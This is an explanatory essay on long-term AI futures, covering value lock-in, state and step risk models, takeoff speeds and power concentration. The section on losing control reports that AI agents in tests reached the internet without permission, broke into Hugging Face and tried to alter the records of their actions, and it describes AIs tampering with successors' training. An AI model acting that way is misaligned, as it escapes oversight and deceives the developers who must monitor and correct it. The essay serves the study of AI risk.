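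A milder form of selection favors groups that save more. Suppose one group reinvests everything it earns, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. If that group starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth, it will own half after about 240 years, but less than 2 percent after 30 years. So if people divide up the resources of space soon after an intelligence explosion, the savers will have had little time to increase their share. This selection also wouldn't produce a single set of values, because groups could save for different reasons, such as helping strangers or building monuments to themselves.

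Advanced AI could also weaken selection between values. Today, a movement that despises business may grow poor because its members run companies badly. If it could hire AIs that were excellent managers whatever goals they served, its beliefs would put it at much less of a disadvantage. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that this might mostly end the tendency for some values to outcompete others. Differences in final goals would then survive because every side had become equally good at achieving the same intermediate aims.

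In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader argues that selection and self-modification will make future people very different from us, so we should expect the future to be neutral in value. Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left bad futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely. Even if our descendants are all unlike us, they could differ from one another, depending on which selection pressures acted on them and who chose their modifications.

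Competition may also end without a winner. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first division of space could last indefinitely. The stars would go to whoever can launch ships first if the rule is first come, first served, or to whoever is rich at the time if they are auctioned. MacAskill thinks this division could come surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. Bostrom's sphere could then consist of thousands of separate territories that differed as much as their founders had.

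### Lock-in

*Lock-in* usually means an arrangement of values or power that becomes practically impossible to reverse. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the future as locked in at some moment if many outcomes were plausible before it and far fewer are plausible afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, suppose either of two countries might come to dominate the world, and one of them does. Its laws may keep changing for centuries, but they may never become what the other country's would have been.

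Past rulers tried to make their systems permanent and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted for 12 years. Foreign armies have overthrown governments, soldiers have rebelled, new technologies have favoured new values, and leaders have died and left power to people who disagreed with them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove all of these causes. A world government has no foreign enemies, and an AI army that is truly loyal doesn't rebel. Once people have invented everything important, no new technology can upset the order. An AI doesn't age, either. (They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, so death may matter less than one would think.)

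Under the proposed method, the rulers would train an AI to understand their constitution, give it the power to enforce it, and store copies in many places. In a hard case, they would start fresh copies of the original AI and take a majority vote among them. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven about once in 2 billion. Voting does not help if the copies all make the same mistake, for instance because their makers misunderstood what they were training, and the method would then preserve that mistake along with everything else.

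Rulers could start without the complete system. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen such terms add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 5 percent chance of losing power in each term, it would have about a 42 percent chance of surviving all 17. But each term is twice as long as the last, so keeping the risk per term constant requires halving the risk per year each time. No government has managed this, so the argument relies on AI making it possible.

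Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, unless it met aliens. They don't claim that anyone will build such a society, and perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that its founders could never change. But they point out that, as with Bostrom's cycles of collapse and recovery, a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. MacAskill compares history to roulette, in which the ball always settles but where it lands depends on the throw.

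The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is about five thousand times as long as our species has existed. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Nobody can test a claim about millions of years. The technical part of the argument for lock-in also assumes that people will learn to give AI exactly the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably.

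If they never learn this, AI with unintended goals may take control and make human disagreements irrelevant. Outcomes could still differ, since different training could produce different unintended goals. MacAskill adds that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. People who fear this outcome for its long-term effects must therefore believe that such a civilisation would be worse than a human one, even a very long time from now. He sees no strong reason to make that judgement but refuse to judge whether the future would go better if the United States or China came to dominate the world.

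## Risk from a lasting condition and risk from a transition

Some people who expect the same singularity on every path conclude that the danger must lie in the period before it. Their argument needs two premises:

1. Every path that civilisation survives leads to the same endpoint.
2. The endpoint is equally good however civilisation reaches it.

If both premises are true, people can change only the risk that comes before the endpoint. The first premise alone does not establish this, because superintelligence could be friendly on some paths and lethal on others, and people could then work to make the friendly paths more likely.

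Humanity can also survive and still lose almost everything. In an interview about his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord tells Andy Fitch about a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has taken over the whole planet and enslaved its people. If a superintelligence kept such a regime in power, civilisation would have reached the endpoint without escaping the danger.

The argument seems stronger than it is because "the danger comes before the singularity" can mean either that the harm happens before the singularity or that the last chance to prevent it comes before. Suppose a builder uses bad steel in a bridge, and the bridge collapses twenty years later. Drivers die in the collapse, but the cause is the steel chosen when the bridge was built. Similarly, a company might misunderstand the goals of a superintelligence it has trained, and the AI might cooperate for ten years before turning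 on people. The harm would come long after the singularity, even though the last chance to prevent it came earlier.

The most important decisions may well come before superintelligence arrives. But they matter because the outcome depends on them, which contradicts the premise that the endpoint is equally good on every path. Anyone who accepts that premise has no reason to care which goals the AI has, and should only want civilisation to reach the endpoint with as little suffering as possible.

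### Hazard rates and two kinds of risk

The *hazard rate* of a disaster is the chance per year, or per month, that it happens if it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the chance of disaster within the year is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹², or about 11 percent. In general, if the cumulative hazard is x, the chance of avoiding the disaster is e⁻ˣ.

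A *state risk* accumulates the longer a condition lasts. A *step risk*, or transition risk, arises once, when a transition is made. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and cites Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) for further discussion. Asteroids are a state risk because one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Creating the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk. Waiting alone does not change how dangerous a step is, so whether to postpone it depends on what people can do with the extra time.

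*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Living with the condition is a state risk, and the operation is a step risk. A patient who waits is more likely to die of the disease but may get a more experienced surgeon. The comparison concerns the interests of people already alive, all of whom will otherwise die.

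AI development can involve both kinds of risk at once. Gan counts the danger of having a model in use as a state risk, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions every month. Training a stronger model is a step risk, because nobody yet knows what its properties will be. A company that makes the same progress more slowly adds months of state risk, and it reduces the step risk only if safety researchers use the extra time well. During a pause in training there is no step risk, but the models already in use remain dangerous.

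### An example with two absorbing states

Suppose superintelligence has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, and some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, has a 0.5 percent chance each year of destroying civilisation first. Either event permanently ends the process. Each year until then, superintelligence is four times as likely as the catastrophe, so it arrives first 80 percent of the time.

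If superintelligence were equally good on every path, the remaining 20 percent would be the only risk, and all of it would come before the endpoint. But suppose that the transition itself has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of survival is then 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent. As a formula, it is

survival = [a/(a + c)] · (1 − s)

Here a is the yearly chance of arrival, c is the yearly chance of an earlier catastrophe (the background hazard) and s is the step risk. Of the 36 percent chance of disaster, 20 percentage points come from the period before superintelligence and 16 from the transition. Removing either risk completely would raise the chance of survival to 80 percent, so working only on the earlier period would miss an equally large opportunity to reduce risk during the transition.

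Now suppose that people slow AI down, so that the yearly chance of arrival falls from 2 to 1 percent. The average wait until one of the two events rises from 40 to 67 years, and superintelligence arrives first only two times in three. This improves survival only if the extra time reduces the step risk from 20 percent to below 4 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the step risk has to fall only below about 16 percent:

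| Yearly arrival | Background hazard | Superintelligence arrives first | Survival, 20% step risk | Survival, 10% step risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 80% | 64% | 72% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 76% | 86% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 73% | 82% |

Suppose that slowing down halves the step risk, from 20 to 10 percent. The chance of survival then falls from 64 to 60 percent with the higher background hazard, but rises from 76 to 82 percent with the lower one. So people who agree completely about AI can still disagree about whether to slow it down if they disagree about the risk of nuclear war.

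The background hazard matters much less if superintelligence is close. Suppose that the yearly chance of arrival is 20 percent and people reduce it to 10 percent, which roughly doubles the average wait from five years to ten. With a background hazard of 0.5 percent, slowing down improves the chance of survival if the step risk falls from 20 percent to below 18 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the step risk only has to fall below 19.6 percent. A few more years of exposure to other catastrophes adds little risk unless those catastrophes are very likely.

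### How dangerous the wait is

A background hazard of 0.5 percent a year is high, because over 75 years it adds up to a 31 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent for a hazard of 0.1 percent. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses results from a tournament in which forecasters estimated such risks. People with strong forecasting records estimated a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and specialists estimated 6 percent. Both figures include extinction caused by AI, so the forecasters' background hazard for extinction must be lower. The forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction much higher, and some of these catastrophes might also end technological civilisation.

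Ord is more worried, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at one in six over about a century, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. If the AI risk is independent of the others, the others together come to about 7 percent, or a little under 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom also judged that the danger of waiting was low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group on his book.

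If these estimates are roughly right, most of the risk in the example comes from the transition. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a 2 percent chance each year that superintelligence arrives, the chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent before superintelligence and 19 percent during the transition to it.

Whether to wait one more year also depends on how fast the step risk is falling. A year's delay adds a risk of c(1 − s), because it exposes people to the background hazard c in the cases where the transition would have gone well. With a step risk s of 20 percent, waiting lowers the total risk if the step risk falls by more than 0.4 percentage points a year when the background hazard is 0.5 percent, or by more than 0.08 points when it is 0.1 percent.

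McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would reduce this by about one percentage point. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percent a year by Ord's estimate, too little to justify hurrying. If alignment research made progress at the rate McAleese guesses, delaying superintelligence by a year would be worthwhile even with a total background risk of 0.5 percent a year.

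McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If a year of research reduced the step risk by only 0.05 points, delay would be a mistake in all the cases in the table. For similar reasons, waiting until superintelligence is perfectly safe may be too cautious. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and warns that selfish actors may rationally accept more.

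The background hazard may also rise during a long wait. Other technologies bring their own step risks, and Bostrom worries particularly about advanced nanotechnology. He argues in *Superintelligence* that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive first, because it could reduce the risks from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not reduce the risks from superintelligence. But this is a reason to hurry only if people would otherwise develop nanotechnology soon.

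### The time of perils

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that it is high now but will later become very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the "time of perils". He imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would learn to limit their use of that power, and the others would perish.

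Ord holds a similar view. In his interview with Fitch, he compares humanity to someone walking along a narrow ledge, with a cliff rising on one side and a drop on the other. He says this period began with the atomic bomb, and he believes it is the most dangerous one humanity will ever face. Humanity cannot turn back, so the aim is to get across.

One version of this view holds that all the danger comes before the singularity, and that humanity is safe once superintelligence arrives. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that the value of surviving this century depends heavily on the risk in later ones. If every century carried a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. Surviving this one would then be worth much less than many people think, because another disaster would probably follow soon.

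Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. He measures it in centuries of human life, each worth as much as the present one:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 |

Reducing risk now is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 percent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Careful precautions could give the first person a long life. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

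People usually think risk is high now because technology has become so destructive. Thorstad objects that this is no reason to expect risk to fall. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so by the same reasoning we should expect risk to rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate argument, and he finds the usual ones too weak.

One reason given for expecting existential risk to fall is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as a single community instead of as rival countries. Thorstad reasons that even for a country with only 5 percent of the world's people, uniting everyone would make existential risk at most about twenty times as important to its government, far less than the increase he thinks the argument needs. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15 percent. Another reason given is that settlements on other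 planets would protect humanity. They would help against asteroids, but a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth would be unlikely to spare a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could protect people from most natural disasters and would make fewer dangerous mistakes than they do. McAleese goes further and says that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, pose no danger itself and could eliminate every other risk.

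This argument gives a reason to expect a large and sudden fall in risk, but only if superintelligence is aligned, so it can't show that risk falls on every path. It also holds only if nobody else's AI remains dangerous. An aligned superintelligence might be unable to stop a rival without starting a war, and a world with several superintelligences could stay dangerous for a long time. If one gained enough control to prevent every catastrophe, the quality of the future would depend on who had chosen its goals and whether anyone could still change them.

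### When faster growth is safer

Risk may also fall because people become richer. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) models an economy that can produce either consumer goods or safety. A poor society values an extra meal more than a small reduction in risk. As people grow richer, another purchase matters less to them and their lives become more worth protecting, so they spend more on safety. In the model, existential risk first rises and then falls, as some economists think pollution does.

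If the risk comes from a transition, stopping growth partway through is dangerous. In *The Risks of Stagnation* (For Our Posterity), Aschenbrenner argues that the world would then stay at high risk until a nuclear war or environmental disaster destroyed it. Faster growth might increase risk at first but would end the dangerous period sooner.

Thorstad doubts that this model fits the risks people fear most. Consumption drives climate change, but advances in technology drive the risks from AI and engineered viruses. Spending more on safety may not help if safety requires dangerous technology, such as a machine that can push asteroids away from the Earth but also toward it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a separate critique, also finds strong objections and concludes that the model should not change people's views much.

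A later paper meets the first of Thorstad's objections by making the hazard rate depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world that has only state risk. The cumulative hazard over the whole future is

X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA, from A₀ to infinity

A is now the level of technology, A₀ is today's level, and δ(A) is the hazard rate at each level. Each level adds its hazard rate, multiplied by the time spent there, to the cumulative hazard. The speed of progress is dA/dt, so faster progress shortens that time.

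For example, suppose civilisation takes 50 years to pass through the dangerous levels, with a hazard of 1 percent a year, and is completely safe afterwards. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the passage takes 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 78 percent. If progress stops halfway, the hazard continues forever and the chance of survival falls to zero.

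Faster progress improves the chance of surviving forever only if the total hazard over time is finite. If a hazard of 0.1 percent a year remains after the dangerous levels, the total is infinite, and catastrophe eventually comes whether or not progress temporarily accelerates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore also rely on risk falling later, and they give Aschenbrenner's argument about wealth as a reason to expect this.

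The result can also reverse if safety measures improve with time instead of with technology, perhaps because laws and treaties take years to negotiate. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve over the years, t. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)¹·⁵, the total hazard is infinite and long-run survival is impossible.

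If ten dangerous experiments each have a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving all of them is about 90 percent whether they take one year or ten. Speed affects this step risk only if it changes how people carry out the experiments. Experiments may be more dangerous when they happen close together, since people have less time to learn from one before starting the next.

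A world with both kinds of risk may therefore have a safest pace. Suppose that at today's pace, state risk contributes 0.2 to the total hazard and step risk contributes 0.05. Suppose also that doubling the pace halves the contribution from state risk and doubles the contribution from step risk. At twice today's pace, each contributes 0.1, and the chance of survival rises from 78 to 82 percent. At four times today's pace, state risk contributes 0.05 and step risk 0.2, so the chance of survival is back at 78 percent. At half today's pace, it is 65 percent.

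The December 2025 version of the paper reaches the same general conclusion. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the risk-minimising growth rate may be finite, but it is positive if there is any state risk. Permanent stagnation can also reduce step risk, since some dangerous experiments never happen.

In the paper's abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest rate "may easily be high". Below this rate, people don't have to choose between higher consumption and lower total risk.

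For AI, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out three conditions under which someone who wants only to reduce total risk should prefer faster development:

- AI speeds up technology in general.
- The hazard comes mainly from the state of technology, or rises roughly in proportion to the speed of progress.
- Governments strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

The last condition is the hardest to believe. Every country benefits when another pays to prevent a global catastrophe, so each has a reason to spend too little. The condition about hazard may also fail for superintelligence if the step becomes much more dangerous when companies rush it.

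The conclusion is also narrower than "faster AI is safer" because, in the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit it to an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. They say their result has no bearing on whether to slow particular kinds of AI or on how strictly to regulate the use of existing AI.

### Risk after superintelligence

Superintelligence might also begin a new period of state risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI makes the economy grow faster but nobody reduces the danger AI poses. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises by the same amount each year.

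Suppose the annual hazard, meaning the chance that civilisation ends in a given year, starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. Civilisation then has a 61 percent chance of lasting a century after AI arrives, but only about a 1 percent chance of lasting three centuries. Most of the risk comes after the supposed endpoint, and faster growth increases it. In another version of the model, the hazard levels off, but a planner who is sufficiently averse to risk will still accept only a very low final hazard, however much growth AI brings.

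Humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough. If the cumulative hazard is 0.1 in the first century after superintelligence and halves every century, the total over all time is 0.2, which leaves an 82 percent chance of lasting forever. If the hazard is instead 0.1/n in the nth century, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually, though civilisation would still have about a 24 percent chance of lasting a hundred million years.

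## What is dangerous before superintelligence, and how takeoff speed changes it

A slow takeoff increases state risk because people spend longer living with AI that is powerful but unreliable, while a fast one increases step risk because they have less time to prepare for the final step. Researchers have disagreed for many years about which to expect, and about whether one AI would get far ahead of all the others.

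### One system or many

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AI takeoff on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in ability. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might become far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. Hanson calls this a "local" explosion. In a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he describes a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finding one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulling ahead. Hanson doubts this will happen and expects many groups to improve together, each building on what the others have learned.

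Yudkowsky gave his main argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). If you spend the interest from a bond, your total earnings grow linearly, but if you buy more bonds with it, they grow exponentially. Human brains have barely changed for thousands of years, yet they have produced roughly exponential growth in technology. Yudkowsky reasoned that once the technology itself does the research, growth should change shape again and either die away or explode. A smooth takeoff at a pace people can follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He compared this to how the Earth's narrow temperature range seems normal to us, though almost all the universe is much hotter or much colder.

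One reader objected that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, and no particular value separates fast from slow. The models of self-improvement support this objection, since an exponent slightly above 1 leads to an explosion only after a century or more. Another reader pointed out that people do all the work at first, so AI has to start on a human timescale.

Yudkowsky also saw in evolution what he called a light suggestion that a few last changes to a mind might make an enormous difference. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, but only humans do science. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. He argued that an AI slightly weaker than the first superhuman one should be almost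 as useful, and that somebody will build it earlier.

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

### What counts as slow

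Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. In AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test that uses economic statistics instead. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it starts its first doubling in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the usual rate. By this test a takeoff of only a few years can be slow, although Bostrom would call it moderate.

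For example, suppose that AI can do any job and its output adds to what people produce, which grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces almost as much as people do. World output has more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff is slow. But at the start of those four years AI accounted for only 1.3 percent of output, and the economy grew by less than 6 percent in the first of them. If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins before world output has doubled over any four-year period, so the takeoff is fast.

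Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means more change earlier, because AI somewhat weaker than superintelligence would already be useful enough to transform the world. In a fast takeoff, life might look fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives. People who expect a slow takeoff should therefore expect governments and companies to make their last decisions about superintelligence while weaker AI is already disrupting economies and militaries.

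### How these positions stand in late 2026

Events so far count against the idea of a small team with tiny resources. According to GovAI, AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. As Christiano's view predicted, AI has also become valuable and taken over part of AI research while still well short of superintelligence.

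No developer has left the rest far behind. GovAI cites a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones. That fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, but a four-month lead could be decisive if progress became fast enough.

Yudkowsky's central prediction remains untested. He expected the real explosion only once AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that its experienced researchers could complete, and AI agents have done badly at open-ended research. Gradual progress so far doesn't show that progress will stay gradual once AI matches human researchers at AI theory.

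Christiano's test is still undecided, because world output has not yet doubled in four years or in one. The test may also miss the danger, because an AI might be able to seize control while growth still looked normal, before companies had put it to work across the economy.

GovAI illustrates what might happen if AI did all AI research, the returns to research stayed at the average of three central estimates, and nothing else held progress back. The first doubling of software quality would take four and a half months, and each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software would be roughly 500 times better and progress would be ten times as fast as today. In Bostrom's terms this is a moderate takeoff. It is slower than Yudkowsky's scenario of weeks or hours, but most laws and treaties take much longer to negotiate.

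### Threats that move faster than defences

The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote the paper with others, all of them in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. Several of the dangers the paper describes require only AI that is very good at some things.

One danger before superintelligence is misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient. Defenders are at less of a disadvantage against cyberattacks, because AI can find and repair a software flaw about as quickly as it can exploit one, though an organisation may take weeks to install the repair.

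The order in which abilities arrive also matters. If a model can help design a pathogen before its developer knows how to block such requests, the danger begins then, even if later models are safe.

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how speed affects decisions by imagining twentieth-century history at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the Americans would have taken a much riskier course.

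AI speeds up some activities and not others. If it sped up everything equally, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the uneven speedup to history moving at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the point to AI companies, where AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research or the company's own deliberation. If a board meets every three months and research becomes ten times as fast, the progress between meetings is what used to take two and a half years.

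GovAI treats all of this as uncertain. AI might surpass people at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them at everything else, which would give society more time. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technologies even after AI had designed them. AI could also speed up safety research and help officials respond faster.

### Conflict and the concentration of power

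A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive military lead has a reason to attack, or threaten to attack, before the rival gets it. GovAI notes that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. This danger exists if one government believes its rival is about to build superintelligence, even if superintelligence is far off or impossible.

Power could also shift within a country. Laws, courts and elections restrain leaders partly because leaders need other people's cooperation. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers, and a president who wants to ignore the courts needs officials. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people can refuse to help. GovAI also worries that groups with secret access to the best AI could use it to manipulate key decision-makers.

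MacAskill and Moorhouse think the risk of people seizing power with AI probably comes before the risk of AI seizing it. An AI acting alone has to gain money, weapons and allies, but an ambitious head of state already has all three, so a less capable system would be enough to help them seize power.

Who could gain such power depends on what drives the intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, one driven only by better software would most likely begin in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If AI also had to improve chip technology, power would extend to countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that also needed more factories would spread power most widely, and might involve China and the Gulf states more heavily. The software explosion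 has the fastest feedback loop, so it would take off fastest, and it also needs the fewest people.

However, rivals often copy a new technology within months, which could preserve the balance between them. A lead would also be less threatening if AI improved defence more than attack.

### Losing control of AI research

As AI does more of the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to recognise them. Having one AI supervise another would help only if the supervisor were reliable, and GovAI describes this as an unsolved problem.

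An AI with unintended goals could also tamper with the training of its successors. For example, it could write training data that gives the next model one of its goals, and that model could do the same to its own successor. A mistake in an early system could then persist into a superintelligence. In that case, the outcome would depend heavily on the starting point, even though each model was more capable than the last.

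AI has already escaped human control on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests that they were supposed to complete separately, but agents set up a makeshift message board and reached the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of their actions. Stan reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models.

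These agents were far from superintelligent, and outside investigators could later reconstruct much of what they did. GovAI worries that more capable agents might keep running on computers their developers don't control, in networks that are hard to shut down.

The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case, but there have been many smaller incidents. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have harmed anyone. The number alone is weak evidence of danger, since it depends on how much the companies use their models and how closely they look for problems. But it makes it hard to argue that the break-in was an isolated accident.

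### Which problems can wait

One appealing argument for ignoring most of these dangers is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take over and nothing else would matter, while one with the right goals could solve the remaining problems better than we can. On this view, people should work only on giving AI the right goals and leave everything else until later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon search for new drugs much faster than chemists can, an extra year of searching by hand helps only the patients who need a drug before AI takes over the search. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to arrive late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for these now, though they would like a few people to become experts.

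Other problems arise before superintelligence can help. AI that floods public debate with persuasive falsehoods may arrive before AI that can reliably correct them. A group might also use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country. We could not then expect a later superintelligence to restore democracy, because the group that abolished it would control the superintelligence.

Other problems arise late, but people can solve them only by acting early. Governments are setting precedents now on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last major space treaty has barely changed in nearly sixty years, so the next one may still apply when companies start to claim asteroids. Choosing better leaders also takes years, and whoever is in office when the intelligence explosion begins will probably still be there when it ends.

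The best time to agree on sharing power is before anyone knows who will have it. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. They could promise now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. After that, the winner has no reason to make such a promise. It may also be able to break an earlier one, so the agreement would need a way to bind it, such as AI systems that both sides had checked and that would refuse to violate the agreement.

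Whether a problem can wait for superintelligence can also depend on what countries agree to beforehand. If they agreed not to send spacecraft to other stars for the time being, they could later ask a superintelligence how to divide the galaxy. Without an agreement, the first country able to launch might settle the question before then.

A takeoff of several years would give governments time to use moderately advanced AI on some of these problems. If takeoff lasted only a few weeks, they would have to rely on the treaties, laws and leaders already in place.

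### Is a slower takeoff safer?

The main advantage of a slow takeoff is that people can learn from mistakes while the mistakes are still small. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a company can change how it isolates and monitors its agents, then find out whether the changes work. This takes months, so if superintelligence arrived three weeks after the first serious incident, nobody would have time to test a remedy.

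But people can ignore a warning, and a gradual increase in danger may be easier to ignore. The EA Forum essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* compares a fast takeoff to the first test of an atomic bomb or the start of a new particle collider. Those events had a clear moment of danger, so scientists could ask beforehand, for example, whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In a slow takeoff, researchers may take many small steps without carefully examining any of them. The author calls this a guess from very few examples. The argument also assumes that people would recognise the decisive step in a fast takeoff, but a laboratory might easily mistake it for a routine training run.

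A slow takeoff also prolongs the period in which terrorists can misuse AI and rivals may strike first. It gives more developers time to catch up, which makes it harder for one company or country to dominate but means that safety depends on more people. In a very fast takeoff, a single well-designed superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, whereas in a slow takeoff it might face several dangerous ones of similar ability.

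Competition also rewards taking risks. Suppose two countries start out equal, but the careful one grows by 20 percent a year while the reckless one grows by 30 percent because it skips safety tests. The reckless country is 17 percent larger after two years and more than twice as large after ten. The careful country may well drop its own tests long before then, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a race to the bottom.

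A slower takeoff seems safer on balance, within the range of speeds that now look plausible. A takeoff that lasts two years instead of one month gives people time to investigate an accident, replace a faulty model or negotiate an emergency agreement, and it adds only about two years of exposure. The case for stretching a takeoff from ten years to forty is weaker, because that adds thirty years of exposure and careful developers would have to resist competition for decades. In both cases the benefit depends on people using the time to correct mistakes.

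### Overhang

An attempt to slow AI down could also make the eventual takeoff faster by leaving an *overhang*, a stock of existing computing power that AI developers cannot yet use well or are not using. Once whatever held them back is gone, they can use all of it at once.

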